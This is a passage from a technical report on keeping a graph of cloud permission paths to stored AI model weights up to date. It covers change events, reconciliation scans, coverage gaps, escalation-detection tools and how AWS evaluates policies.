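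Findings about access from outside the organisation arrive sooner. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, they can take up to 30 minutes to update after someone edits a resource's policy. A change to a resource control policy doesn't trigger a new check, so its effect may not appear until the next periodic scan, up to 24 hours later. If such a policy were the only thing blocking outside access to weights-prod, an engineer could loosen it in the morning and the analyzer might not report the new access until the next day.

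None of these products meets a five-minute target, but they are still useful as an independent check on the team's own graph. AWS's internal analysis is particularly useful because AWS knows its own policy rules best.

### Protecting the collector and the graph

The collector can read security settings in all 200 accounts, and its output includes the shortest routes to the weights. An intruder who obtained the collector's access or its output would have much less searching to do.

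Cartography's *AWS Configuration* describes a setup that works at the ride-hailing company Lyft. A role in a central account can assume a read-only role in every other account, and the read-only roles use SecurityAudit, AWS's ready-made policy for reading security settings. The sample trust policy trusts the whole central account, so an administrator there could let any other principal use the read-only roles. It is safer to name the collector's role in the trust policy and to run the collector in an account used for nothing else.

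The collector has to record who can read the weights without reading them itself, so the team can explicitly deny it permission to read files, decrypt data or change permissions. In AWS, an explicit denial overrides any policy that allows those actions. The graph should also include the collector as a node, so that a path from it to the weights would raise an alert like any other. The collector's temporary credentials last an hour by default but can be shortened to a minimum of 15 minutes, which is ample if each account takes five seconds. The team knows when the collector runs, so it should immediately investigate any use of the read-only roles at other times.

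The graph needs at least as much protection as the collector. Cartography recommends running the collector and the database on separate machines. The collector can then be allowed to upload snapshots but not to search the graph, so stealing its credentials doesn't also expose the graph. Most engineers need to see only the paths that involve their own roles. Old snapshots need the same restrictions, since a path from last month may still be open.

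Write access to the graph also matters, because someone who can delete an edge can hide a path from the defenders. In October 2026, SpecterOps restricted BloodHound's destructive database controls to administrators. A team that builds its own graph should do the same and keep the raw snapshots where those administrators can't change them, so it can rebuild the graph and compare the two versions.

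## Updating the graph from change events

Cloud providers record permission changes as they happen. A program that listens for these records can update the graph within minutes by rereading one role, bucket or key instead of going through all 200 accounts. But the records sometimes arrive late, twice, in the wrong order or not at all, so the graph also needs a reconciliation scan, which is a full collection run that finds any changes the program missed.

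The alternative to using change events is to read every resource very often, which soon becomes impractical. AWS's *Enhancing multi-account activity monitoring with event-driven architectures* gives the example of 1,000 accounts with 100 resources each. Reading every resource every five minutes would take more than 28 million requests a day, and nearly all would return unchanged settings.

### From the edit to the graph

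Suppose that ci-deploy already has permission to request the role backup, and that only backup's trust policy stands in the way. At 10:00 an engineer makes Change 1 by adding ci-deploy to that policy. The update then takes six steps:

1. The engineer's request, named UpdateAssumeRolePolicy, reaches IAM, the AWS service that stores users, roles and their policies. IAM saves the new trust policy.
2. IAM reports the request to CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests. The resulting change event includes the time, the engineer's identity, the role's name, the new policy and a unique ID.
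3. CloudTrail passes the event to EventBridge, a service that routes messages between programs. The account needs an active trail, the setting that makes CloudTrail deliver events.
4. A rule in EventBridge recognises the event by its name and forwards it to a queue in the security team's account.
5. A worker program takes the event from the queue and notes the account and the role. It then uses the collector's read-only access to request backup's current policies from IAM.
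6. The worker replaces the graph's data on backup with what it has just read, records the time of the reading, and only then deletes the event from the queue. If it crashes earlier, another worker can pick up the same event.

The graph now has an arrow from ci-deploy to backup.

The rule in step 4 has to be in the Region where the event appears. IAM serves all Regions from us-east-1 in Northern Virginia, and an AWS troubleshooting article explains that its events appear only there. But if the engineer makes change 2 by editing the key's own policy to let backup decrypt, the event appears in the key's Region. Each of the 200 accounts therefore needs a rule in us-east-1 and another in every other Region where it has keys or buckets. A new account sends no events until somebody adds the rules, so they should be part of the standard set-up for new accounts.

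### Why the worker rereads the role

The event describes a request, so the new trust policy it contains may not match the role's current state. Copying that policy straight into the graph would save a few API calls but could make the graph inaccurate.

CloudTrail logs failed requests as well as successful ones. If IAM rejects an engineer's edit to a trust policy, the event still contains the policy the engineer tried to set, along with an error code. A worker that overlooked the code would add an arrow to the graph for access that was never granted. Events can also be incomplete. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* explains that CloudTrail omits a request's parameters if they exceed 100 KB, and that it sometimes sends a later event to correct a missing or wrong field. A trust policy is far too short to reach that limit, but other requests can.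 Some events describe only part of a change. When an engineer attaches an existing policy to a role, the event identifies the policy but doesn't include its text, so the worker has to look it up.

AWS advises programs to request more data only when the event lacks something they need. Following this advice would save little here, because even with 2,000 permission changes a day across the organisation, rereading at three requests per change would take 6,000 requests, about half as many as one full run.

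Rereading can miss short-lived changes. If the engineer reverses Change 1 after 30 seconds and the worker reads the role after 60, the graph will never show the arrow. The worker should therefore keep the event and compare the policy in it with the one it reads from the role. If the request succeeded and the two policies differ, the worker should record the event's version in the graph's history as a path that was briefly open.

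### What each provider offers

AWS has three sources of change events, and Azure's activity log is the nearest equivalent on that cloud.

| Source | What the team receives | Documented delay |
|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail files | Batches of events, saved in a bucket | About 5 minutes on average |
| EventBridge | Single events | Close to real time |
| AWS Config | The changed resource's new settings | Within minutes |
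| Azure activity log | Records of changes to Azure resources | 30 seconds to 20 minutes |

CloudTrail delivers log files slowly but dependably. AWS designs it to deliver each event to the bucket at least once. If the bucket is unreachable, CloudTrail keeps trying for 30 days, according to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*. An organisation-wide trail automatically includes new accounts, and the accounts it covers can't change or delete it. The team can also check whether anyone has altered a file since delivery.

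EventBridge is faster but has a weaker delivery guarantee. It receives IAM's events through CloudTrail, and AWS describes their delivery to CloudTrail as "best effort", which it defines as trying to send every event, though in rare cases one may not arrive. IAM's events don't have the stronger level, durable delivery, which means that each event is delivered at least once. An event lost between IAM and CloudTrail will also be missing from the CloudTrail files.

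When a resource changes, AWS Config requests the current settings of that resource and related ones, then sends out the result. It also checks resources periodically for changes that no request caused. AWS says that recording is best effort and can take longer than usual. If several people edit a role in quick succession, Config may record only the final state. Config is a reasonable choice for a team that already pays for it and can accept a delay of some minutes, but AWS doesn't recommend it for detecting threats in real time.

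On Azure, the team has to track resources and identities separately. The activity log covers resources, but Microsoft gives its delay as up to 20 minutes, four times the example's target. Azure also keeps change records that help investigators by listing a resource's properties before and after a change. Before relying on these records, the team should make a test change to a role assignment and confirm that it appears in them.

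For identities, the collector can send a delta query to Microsoft Graph, the interface to the directory. The query includes a token from the previous one, and the reply lists only the users, groups and other objects that have changed since. This is still polling, so the delay depends on how often the collector sends the query, but a collector that has been offline for an hour can continue from its last token if the token hasn't expired. The directory's logs are another option, but Microsoft warns that data can take 24 hours to start appearing in a newly connected security tool and up to three days in a new Log Analytics workspace. The first graph therefore has to come from a full scan.

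A collector that polls a log can also miss records that appear after it has read past their timestamps. Secureworks' *Office 365 and Azure Data Availability* describes a remedy for Microsoft's records in which the collector reads only up to a point before the present, often in several parallel streams with different lags. A short lag gets most records quickly, and a longer one picks up records that arrive late.

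A Google Cloud asset inventory feed sends a message with the new state whenever a resource or its access policy changes. One feed can cover a whole organisation, including projects created later, so it needs much less set-up than EventBridge. Messages can repeat or arrive out of order, so rereading the resource is worthwhile here too.

### How long CloudTrail really takes

The best public measurement of CloudTrail's delay, *How fast is CloudTrail today?* (Cox, 2023), is three years old and uses a week of events from the security company Tracebit's own AWS accounts. It calculates the delay for each event by subtracting the time of the request from the time the event's log file in the bucket was last modified.

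The average delay was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of events arrived within just over five. Fewer than 1 in 3,000 took longer than 10 minutes, but the slowest took more than 16 hours. Cox looked at the events that were hours late and found nothing unusual about them.

The average delay is a poor guide for a quiet account. In Tracebit's busiest Region the average was 2 minutes 44 seconds, while in a Region with very little activity nearly every event took five minutes. Cox suggests that CloudTrail starts a five-minute timer when the first event arrives, collects later events, and writes the file when the timer ends. Events in a busy account arrive throughout those five minutes, so they wait half that time on average, while a lone event waits the full five minutes. A sample of 1,000 events from each account and Region fitted this explanation well.

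In the example, this rules out CloudTrail files as the main source, because a typical event from a quiet account would miss the five-minute target before the worker started. At 10 relevant changes a day, or 3,650 a year, about one a year would arrive more than 10 minutes late. These figures come from one company's accounts, and nobody seems to have published a similar measurement since. Cox published the queries, so a team can repeat the measurement on its own log in an afternoon.

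Figures for EventBridge are harder to find. AWS (2024) announced that it had cut the service's latency by up to 94% since January 2023, measured from when an event enters EventBridge to the first attempt to deliver it. That excludes the time IAM and CloudTrail take to send the event to EventBridge. EventBridge's own metrics can also exclude this time, so the worker should record the difference between each event's timestamp and its arrival time.

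### Duplicates, wrong order, losses and bursts

Duplicate events do little harm, since rereading backup for each one produces the same node. To avoid extra requests, the worker can store the IDs of recent events and skip any it has already handled. When one account uses another account's key, each account gets its own event with a different ID. Both events share a second ID, which the worker can use to match them.

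Events can also arrive in the wrong order. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* says that the log files list them in no specific order, and EventBridge doesn't guarantee order either. Suppose an engineer removes ci-deploy from backup's trust policy at 10:00 and restores it at 10:02, but the events arrive in reverse. A worker that copied their contents would apply the removal last and hide a real path. Rereading the policy after each event avoids this, because an event always arrives after its change, so the reread returns either that change or something newer. Once the worker has handled the last event, the node is up to date.

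That argument assumes a single worker. With two workers, one might read backup just before a change and write its result after the other has written a newer result. The graph should therefore reject any reading that began before the one it already has.

Lost events are more serious because nothing in the graph reveals them. If the queue is unavailable, EventBridge retries for 24 hours and up to 185 times by default, then drops the event, according to AWS's *How EventBridge retries delivering events*. A dead-letter queue, a separate queue for events that could not be delivered, can catch these events. Each one is a change the graph may lack, so its arrival should trigger an alert. A slower worker can also read the CloudTrail files and reread any resource whose event never came through EventBridge. This also reveals accounts that lack the forwarding rule. Only a reconciliation scan can find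 a change that CloudTrail never recorded, either because IAM's report was lost or because that kind of change produces no event.

Large outages delay many events at once. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an incident in us-east-1 that lasted about 14 and a half hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. Partway through, AWS was working through a backlog of EventBridge and CloudTrail events, according to its status updates, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Amazon AI* (2025). Converge Digest reported that AWS Config still had a backlog after all services had returned to normal. Events were up to four hours late in an earlier incident in the same Region, according to IsDown's *CloudTrail event delivery delays* (2022).

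Every IAM event passes through us-east-1, so a backlog there can make the graph out of date for all 200 accounts at once. During an outage, the worker receives no events, just as it would if nothing had changed. To detect an outage, the team can have a program edit the description of a harmless test role every few minutes and raise an alarm if the event doesn't arrive. The pipeline can then switch to direct scans until events return. If the scans also fail, the graph should at least show the time of its last successful reading.

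A deployment can also produce too many events at once. If it edits all 60 roles in an account and the worker rereads each one separately, the worker makes at least 180 requests, and AWS may throttle them. AWS suggests queuing the requests and spacing them out, or using the same bulk request as a full run. In the example, the bulk read takes two requests per account, one for each page, which is fewer than rereading a single role. The worker can wait 10 or 20 seconds for related events to arrive and then read the whole account once. It should first handle events about weight buckets, their keys and the roles that lead to them, because time in the queue counts towards the five minutes.

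### Permissions on record and permissions in force

A revoked path can still work after its edge is gone from the graph, because a provider stores a new policy in one place and then copies it to the many servers that check requests. Until the copying finishes, some servers still apply the old policy.

On AWS, an IAM change usually takes effect within seconds. IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2023) records a December 2023 incident in which new and recently edited users, roles and policies took longer than usual to take effect, while existing ones worked normally. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* advises customers to verify that a change has spread before anything important depends on it.

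Google's documented delays are longer:

| Change | Typical delay | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| Editing an allow or deny policy | 2 minutes | 7 minutes or longer |
| Changing a group's membership | Several minutes | Hours or longer |

These figures come from Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*. It adds that removing someone from a group generally takes longer than adding them, and that changes to a group inside another group take longer still. When someone has to lose access to the weights quickly, the team should therefore also edit a policy to deny that person access directly.

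Deleted credentials can also take time to stop working. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, May 2026) reported ten trials in which deleted keys worked for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of around 16. Google first declined to fix this, then reopened the report as an urgent bug. Service account keys, which matter more for weight storage, stopped working after about five seconds.

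If the engineer removes ci-deploy from backup's trust policy, ci-deploy can't start a new session as backup, but any existing session continues until it expires. AWS limits sessions to an hour when one role assumes another. An administrator can end them sooner by denying all requests from sessions that began before a given time.

It is safest to add edges to the graph immediately and remove them late. A new edge may appear a few seconds before the access works, which does no harm. When a permission disappears, the graph can mark its edge as closing and keep it in searches until the provider's delay has passed and any open sessions have ended. Google groups have no documented maximum delay, so their edges should stay until a test shows that the provider refuses access.

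These delays also affect the freshness target, because a path isn't closed until the provider enforces the change. Against the eight-minute intruder, Google's typical two-minute delay cuts the time left for detecting a change from five minutes to three. If the delay is seven minutes, the path stays open too long even if detection is instant.

### Schedule, events or both

Scans and events fail in different ways, which is the main reason to combine them.

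| | Nightly scan only | Events only | Events and nightly scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a new path to appear | Up to a day | Usually minutes | Usually minutes |
| A one-hour grant | Missed 96% of the time | Usually recorded | Usually recorded |
| A change whose event gets lost | Found by the next scan | Missing until the resource changes again | Found by the next scan |

Scheduled updates alone are enough for a small organisation that aims to keep its graph no more than a day old, and they are much simpler to run. Relying on change events alone is too risky for the graph's weights. AWS says that its Access Analyzer, in rare cases, receives no notification of an edited policy and finds the change in its periodic scan instead.

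How often the reconciliation scan should run depends on how many events go missing. Let λ be the number of relevant changes a day, *p* the fraction whose events never arrive, and *S* the number of days between scans. The graph then misses *p*λ changes a day. Each stays missing for *S*/2 days on average, so as long as losses are rare, the graph lacks at least one change for a fraction of the time close to

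*p*λ*S* / 2

If the team wants to keep this fraction below a limit ε, it needs

*S* ≤ 2ε / (*p*λ)

For the example's 10 changes a day, that gives the following intervals:

| Events lost | Changes missed per year | Scan interval for ε = 1% | Scan interval for ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37 | 4.8 hours | 29 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 2 days | 4.8 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 20 days | 2 days |

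The formula limits how often the graph is wrong, but a particular path can still stay hidden for the whole of *S*. Twenty days is far too long for a path to the weights to stay hidden, however rarely events are lost, so the team should also set a maximum of perhaps a day. A full run every night then meets the 1% limit if no more than 1 event in 500 is lost. An hourly run that covers all the roles but only the 40 weight buckets and their keys meets the 0.1% limit even if 1 event in 200 is lost.

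AWS doesn't publish a loss rate, but the team can estimate it from the scans by counting one lost event whenever a scan finds a difference that no event explains. If *n* changes go by without a loss, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. A month with 300 relevant changes and no losses shows only that the rate is below 1 in 100. Counting every permission change in the organisation is faster. At 1,000 changes a day, three days without a loss would lower the bound to 1 in 1,000. The count of lost events will be slightly low, because a scan can't find a permission that somebody granted and removed since the previous scan. Harmless test changes don't have this problem, because the team knows exactly how many it made.

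Scans and event updates can also interfere with each other. A scan that reads backup at 10:00 and loads its results at 10:19 could overwrite an update the worker made at 10:05. The rule against accepting older readings prevents this, as long as each reading keeps its own start time. The scan's clean-up step should likewise delete only edges last confirmed before the scan began.

The calculation assumes that losses are independent, but an outage or a broken rule can lose hundreds of events at once. A month without losses is little help in predicting the next outage, so the team should start a scan as soon as event delivery recovers rather than wait for the next scheduled one.

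## What collection through cloud APIs misses

Scans and change events both depend on the cloud's APIs, the interfaces through which programs send it requests. If the APIs don't return a permission, or the collector doesn't request it, the permission will be missing from the graph however often the pipeline runs. These gaps have several causes, each with its own remedy, and testing finds only some of the gaps.

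### Permissions the collector can't read

An AWS encryption key's own policy determines whether the account's IAM policies can grant access to the key. If the key's policy lacks the standard statement that allows this, the collector's read-only permissions don't apply to that key. Vanta, which sells compliance software, gives this as a reason its collector may fail to fetch a key's details. The graph may therefore lack the keys that a team has locked down most carefully.

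The remedy is to add a statement to the key's policy that lets the collector read the policy and the key's grants but not decrypt. Vanta's easier fix, restoring the standard statement, would be a mistake for weights-key because any policy in the account could then grant permission to decrypt.

A failed read can also look like a clean result. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer error findings* includes an example record for a key that the analyzer had no permission to examine. The field for details of outside access is empty, and only a separate error code, ACCESS_DENIED, shows that the read failed. A program that ignored the code would report that no outsider could use the key.

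### Accounts, Regions and resource types outside the run

AWS lists ten Regions, including Zurich and Spain, where AWS Config can't record users, groups and roles. These identities exist across all Regions, so recording them in one older Region is enough, but a team that ran Config only in Zurich would have no roles in its inventory. AWS also suggests that customers can run short-lived workloads in a separate account with Config turned off, to avoid a large number of records. Training jobs on temporary machines are short-lived workloads, so the account without Config could be the one that contains train-job.

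Products also limit which resources can be targets. Google Cloud's attack simulations can treat AWS buckets and Azure storage accounts as high-value resources, but not AWS disk snapshots or either provider's container registries. A copy of the weights in an excluded resource would never be a simulated target, however exposed it was. AWS's internal access analysis also covers fewer resource types than its external access analysis.

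To find such gaps, the team can list every combination of account, Region and resource type in use, and when each was last read in full. The provider's bill is a good independent source for this list. If the company pays for storage in a Region where the collector has found none, the collected data is incomplete.

### What a sample of accounts shows

Reading only some of the accounts saves requests, but the graph loses paths faster than it loses accounts. Suppose the collector reads *n* of *N* accounts, chosen at random. The probability that it reads all *k* accounts on a particular path is

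[*n*(*n* − 1)…(*n* − *k* + 1)] / [*N*(*N* − 1)…(*N* − *k* + 1)]

For half of the 200 accounts and a path that crosses three of them, this is (100 × 99 × 98) / (200 × 199 × 198), or about 12%.

| Accounts read | Path in one account | Across two | Across three | Across five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 | 50% | 25% | 12% | 3% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |
| 190 of 200 | 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% |
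| 198 of 200 | 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% |

Many teams accidentally collect from only some of their accounts. If somebody forgot to create the collector's role in 10 of 200 accounts, and those accounts are typical, about one in seven paths that span three accounts will be incomplete in the graph.

A team that can't read every account every night should read one half of them one night and the other half the next, keeping both sets of results. This covers every account with data at most two days old. If the team instead read a random half each night and discarded earlier results, it would need 23 nights to have a 95% chance of seeing a given three-account path at least once.

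Another option is to work backward from the weights. In AWS, access from another account normally requires a policy in the receiving account that allows it. The collector can therefore start with the accounts that hold weights, read the other accounts their policies allow in, and continue until no new ones appear. It should also include the accounts that administer the organisation and staff sign-in, since they can grant access elsewhere. If the policies are narrow, the collector may need to read only a handful of accounts, but if a single policy allows access from the whole organisation, it has to read all 200. This method also won't find copies of the weights in accounts it never reads.

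### Access defined outside the cloud's identity system

Training often runs on a cluster, a group of machines managed together by software such as Kubernetes, which has its own permissions. Suppose jobs on the cluster run as train-job. Anyone with permission on the cluster to start one can then run a program that reads the weights, even if no cloud policy mentions them. To show this, the team needs a second collector that reads the cluster's permissions and draws an edge to train-job from everyone who can start a job.

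Policy Analyzer, a Google Cloud tool that lists who has access to a resource, leaves out cluster permissions and storage access control lists. These can grant access separately from the main policies, so the tool's results can miss real attack paths. It also leaves out policies that deny access, so the results can include false paths. A team that relies on the tool has to correct both kinds of error.

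Outside identity providers cause a similar problem. Many companies manage staff groups in a separate sign-in system, and the cloud grants access to each group as a whole. Policy Analyzer lists at most 1,000 members of each group. Google's Policy Troubleshooter, which checks one principal's access to one resource, doesn't accept workforce identities (people who sign in through an outside provider), according to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot IAM permissions*. The remedy is to collect group memberships from the sign-in system, along with who can edit each group, because an editor can add anyone.

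### Credentials already issued

The graph shows which identities have access but not who holds their credentials. If an engineer downloaded a service account's key file and left a copy on a shared machine, anyone who can use that machine can act as the service account, but the cloud's policies don't show that access.

The team can list all long-lived keys with their owners, ages and last recorded use, then replace them with temporary credentials where possible. Google has supported automatic expiry for new service account keys since 2023, and organisations created since May 2024 block new service account keys by default, according to Google Cloud's *IAM release notes*. Older organisations have to enable that restriction themselves.

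The recorded date of a key's last use can be wrong. For ten days in June 2022, a fault at Google caused some keys to be recorded as used when they had not been. Google fixed the fault, but each false date remains until the key is next used, so a key that appears to have been last used that month may have been idle for much longer.

### Access that changes without an event

When AWS adds a permission to one of its managed policies, every role with that policy gains the permission, even though nobody has changed anything in the customer's account. AWS Config misses the change because it records only the policies that customers write. The collector should read the text of every AWS managed policy in use, compare it with the previous version, and treat any difference as a change to every role that has the policy. Each policy needs to be read only once for all 200 accounts, so an hourly check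 takes few requests.

A provider can also introduce a new way to grant access. In March 2026, Google made generally available a type of policy entry that covers all the service accounts in a project, folder or organisation. A collector written before then might not recognise such an entry. Collectors should report anything they can't interpret instead of skipping it.

A path can also open on a set date. If a policy lets backup decrypt from 1 January, the graph correctly shows no access on 31 December, and the access begins the next day without an edit or an event. Google's Policy Analyzer can test a date condition for a chosen time, and it marks conditions it can't evaluate as CONDITIONAL. Since April, Google's temporary access service has also let people schedule requests up to seven days ahead. For both cases, the graph can store start and end times on each edge and include any path that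 will open within the next week.

### Copies of weights nobody listed

Any principal that can read the weights can save a copy wherever it has write access, so the graph can narrow the search for unlisted copies by showing where each reader of weights-prod can write. The team then looks there for unusually large files or folders, since a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB.

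Comparing files with the original weights finds exact copies but misses any that are compressed or in a different format. A more reliable method is to have training and backup jobs label the weights as they save them, and to ask the owner of any large unlabelled folder what it contains. The collector cannot find copies outside the company's clouds, although access logs may show the download.

### Escalation methods the tools don't know

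Even a tool that has collected every policy misses a path if it doesn't recognize that a certain combination of permissions gives control of another identity. Security researchers call gaining control this way privilege escalation. *IAM Vulnerable*, published by the security company Bishop Fox in 2021, found that some tools examined policies one at a time, so they missed cases in which a principal got one of the required permissions from each of two policies.

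Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) presents a public catalogue of escalation methods and reports that four free tools tested that year found between 14 and 22 of 31 known methods. Of the 65 methods then in the catalogue, 27 went undetected by every open-source tool that Datadog evaluated. AWS keeps adding services, which bring new methods, and some of the tools are no longer maintained.

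In *TAC* (2023, since revised), Hu, Wang and colleagues tested three tools that had full access to the configuration, as a defender's collector should. They also built their own detector after reviewing more than 14,000 AWS operations for ways permissions can pass from one identity to another. They grouped these ways into 219 patterns.

| Tool | Missed, 500 synthetic cases | Missed, 31 public cases | Missed, 2 company cases |
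|---|---|---|---|
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | both |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | both |
| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | both |
| Hu and colleagues' detector | 0% | 0% | none |

Each of the two company cases included a path of at least five steps, which suggests that older tools are weakest on long chains, but two cases are a very small sample. The perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because a language model generated the synthetic cases from documented attacks, and Hu and colleagues drew on much of the same documentation for their patterns. An escalation method that nobody has documented would probably be missing from both the synthetic cases and the patterns.

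The choice of test cases can reverse a ranking. haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths*, a post on a personal blog, reports that the scanners covered from 7% to 93% of the paths, but 44% of the paths came from the catalogue of one of the tools, apparently the author's own. On the other 32 paths, Cloudsplaining found 20 and PMapper only 14, the reverse of their order in Hu and colleagues' results. A team choosing a tool should therefore test the candidates on the cloud services the team uses.

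In *SkyEye*, Nguyen, Ho and To (2025) studied what tools can discover with credentials that reveal only part of an account. They built 22 AWS scenarios, most with restricted credentials, and scored each tool on the share of policies it found for the relevant users, groups and roles. Their own tool, also called SkyEye, combines what it finds through several credentials and chains of roles. It scored 1.00 in 20 scenarios and averaged 0.99, while the five other tools in the results averaged between 0.04 and 0.15.

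That gap is weak evidence about a defender's pipeline. Nguyen and colleagues designed the scenarios themselves, and several require techniques that their paper introduces. In one scenario, where the credentials could make the same bulk request that the collector uses in a full run, Pacu and another tool, enumerate-iam, also scored 1.00. A defender can grant the collector permission to make that request, which is better than inferring what it can't read. The scores also don't cover bucket and key policies, so a tool could score 1.00 without establishing whether backup can decrypt with weights-key.

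### Planting known paths

A team can measure coverage directly by creating attack paths and checking whether the graph shows them. Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026) offers more than 100 ready-made AWS environments, each with a known weakness. In one, a user can reach a bucket through a chain of three roles, so a correct graph should show that the user and all three roles can read it. Because the environments are vulnerable, Datadog warns against putting them in production accounts or any account connected to production. They belong in an isolated test organisation, where they show which kinds of edge the graph builder can detect.

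Production needs harmless paths, which test whether the collector reaches every account and how long it takes. The team can create a decoy bucket of random data with its own key, and add it to the list of weight storage so that the pipeline treats it as real. It then creates two test roles that only the testing program can use, and makes two changes:

1. Let the first role assume the second, which can read the bucket but can't decrypt. The graph should show no path to the data.
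2. Let the second role decrypt. The graph should now show that both roles can read the data.

These mirror Changes 1 and 2, so they also test whether the graph requires both permissions at the last step. The program measures how long the new path takes to appear after the second change, then removes the permission and measures how long the path takes to disappear. Repeating the test across accounts and Regions, and granting the permission in different ways, covers more of the pipeline.

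Suppose the team runs 60 such tests in a month. The graph shows 57 of the paths within five minutes and two more after the nightly scan, but never shows the last one. The 95% success rate is useful to report, but the three failures matter more. The late paths might be in a Region with no rule for forwarding events, and the missing one might depend on a key that the collector can't read. Even if all 60 tests had succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5%, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to lost events. That limit would hold only for paths like the planted ones, and the team can't plant kinds of paths it hasn't thought of.

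### Noticing a silent collector

A collector that has stopped produces no alerts, so its silence can be mistaken for a sign that the organisation is secure. The team therefore needs a separate program, preferably in another account, that raises an alarm if no report arrives after a scheduled run. If the alarm were part of the collector, the same failure could stop both. For a nightly run that normally takes 19 minutes, the program could wait 40 minutes before raising the alarm.

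A run can finish after reading only 188 of 200 accounts, so the report should give, for each account, the time of the last complete reading, the number of items of each type, and any requests that AWS refused. The alarm can then be stricter for the accounts that matter most, perhaps going off after an hour without a complete reading for an account with weights and after a day for any other.

### Comparing predictions with access logs

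The provider's logs offer a check that doesn't depend on the graph, since anyone who reads the weights must have had access. The team first has to turn on logging of individual file reads, which AWS leaves off by default. Let *L* be the set of principals that the logs show reading the weights, and *P* the set that the graph said could read them at the time. Recall on observed access is

|*P* ∩ *L*| / |*L*|

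Suppose the logs show 400 readers over 90 days and the graph predicted 388 of them. Recall is 388/400, or 97%. Each of the other 12 proves there is a gap in the graph, and the team should trace every one. Some may have used a temporary grant that was added and removed between snapshots. Others may have had access through a policy that the collector couldn't read.

The 97% covers only paths that someone used. Suppose 1,000 principals could read the weights but only 400 ever did. The logs contain no information about the other 600, and the graph might have predicted all of them or none. Its recall over all 1,000 could therefore be anywhere from 38.8% to 98.8%.

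Results are probably also worse for the unused paths. People use the access they know about, which usually comes from ordinary, well-documented permissions. Unintended paths can go unused until an intruder finds them. Most of the roles in the Qubole intrusions, for example, had no other recent use.

The figure can be too high even for paths in use. If ci-deploy assumes the backup role and reads a file, the log entry for that read names backup, so a graph that includes backup but has no edge from ci-deploy would still score 100%. To find the missing edge, the team has to match each read with the earlier role-assumption event and follow the chain back to the original principal.

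A refused request can also reveal a false path in the graph, for example if the graph shows that backup can read the weights but the log shows that AWS refused its request to read them. The team should first check that the request met any conditions in the policies, such as where it had to come from.

### "No path found" and "could not determine"

If the collector can't read weights-key's policy, a simple graph has no decryption edges for that key, which implies that no identity can read the weights. This is wrong, because the running training job reads them. The graph needs a way to mark access to the key as unknown.

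Google Cloud's *IAM Policy Troubleshooter V1 API* defines four possible answers for a single permission: granted, not granted, dependent on a condition, and unknown because the caller can't see all the relevant policies. Hu and colleagues also store unknowns in a second version of their detector, which asks the customer about individual permissions. But in their design a permission stays unknown whether the customer declines to answer or says that it doesn't exist. That works for a tool that only has to confirm attacks, but a defender who wants to rule out a path needs to record a definite no separately from an unknown.

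For weight storage, Google's four answers translate into four edge states:

| State | When it applies | What to store |
|---|---|---|
| Present | A complete reading shows the permission | Time of the reading |
| Absent | A complete reading shows no such permission | Time of the reading |
| Conditional | Access depends on something the graph can't evaluate | The condition, with any start and end times |
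| Undetermined | The collector couldn't read or interpret a relevant policy | The reason, the last attempt and the last known state |

One marker on an unreadable key can replace a separate undetermined edge from each of the 12,000 principals, because the search program can treat the marker as a possible edge from any of them. The graph doesn't need to store absent edges individually either, because any edge that a complete reading didn't find is absent.

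The program answers a question about access by searching the graph twice. The first search uses only edges that are present. The second also treats conditional and undetermined edges as present. If the first search finds a path, the principal can read the weights. If only the second finds a path, the answer is "could not determine". If neither finds a path, the answer is "no path found", which applies only to the kinds of edge that the graph covers.

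Suppose the key's policy has been unreadable from the start, and Change 1 has just let ci-deploy assume backup. The first search finds no principals. The second finds train-job and backup, which can read the bucket, and ci-deploy, which can assume backup. If the collector has read everything else, only these three need to be checked by hand, because the other 11,997 principals can't get permission to read the bucket and so have no path to the weights, whatever the key's policy allows.

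An undetermined path to the weights should have an owner and a deadline, perhaps a day, like any other security finding. Otherwise the list grows until everyone ignores it. The team should also prioritize the policies that leave the most paths undetermined. If 30 paths depend on one unreadable key policy, adding a single statement to that policy could resolve them all.

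## Working out which edges a policy change affects

After the collector reads a changed policy, the pipeline has to work out which edges to add to the graph or remove from it. For each edge, it must answer a question such as whether backup may decrypt with weights-key, and the answer can depend on half a dozen documents owned by different teams. The pipeline therefore needs a rule for answering each question. It also needs a record of which documents each answer depends on, so that it doesn't have to recompute everything after one edit.

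### How AWS decides a request

AWS refuses every request by default. For a request to succeed, some policy must allow it and no applicable policy may deny it, since one deny overrides any number of allows, according to AWS (2025). Several kinds of policy can't grant access at all and only limit it. These include service control policies, resource control policies and permissions boundaries, which cap what a single user or role can do. For a role, a simplified version of the rule is

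allowed = *G* ∧ *B* ∧ *S* ∧ *C* ∧ ¬*X*

- *G*: the policies that can grant access do so.
- *B*: the role's boundary allows the action, or the role has no boundary.
- *S*: the service control policies above the role's account allow the action.
- *C*: the resource control policies above the resource's account allow it.
- *X*: some applicable policy explicitly denies it.

*S* needs an allow at every level from the top of the organisation down to the account, as AWS's *SCP evaluation* explains. *G* depends on the type of request. The table follows SpecterOps' description of how AWSHound evaluates policies.

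| Request | What *G* requires |
|---|---|
| Read a bucket in the same account | The role's own policies or the bucket's policy |
| Read a bucket in another account | The role's own policies and the bucket's policy |
| Assume a role | The caller's own policies and the role's trust policy |
| Decrypt with a key in the same account | The key's policy, or a key grant, or the role's own policies if the key's policy lets them count |

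If an engineer makes Change 2 in backup's own policy but weights-key's policy doesn't allow backup's policy to grant access, backup still can't decrypt, so the graph should gain no edge.

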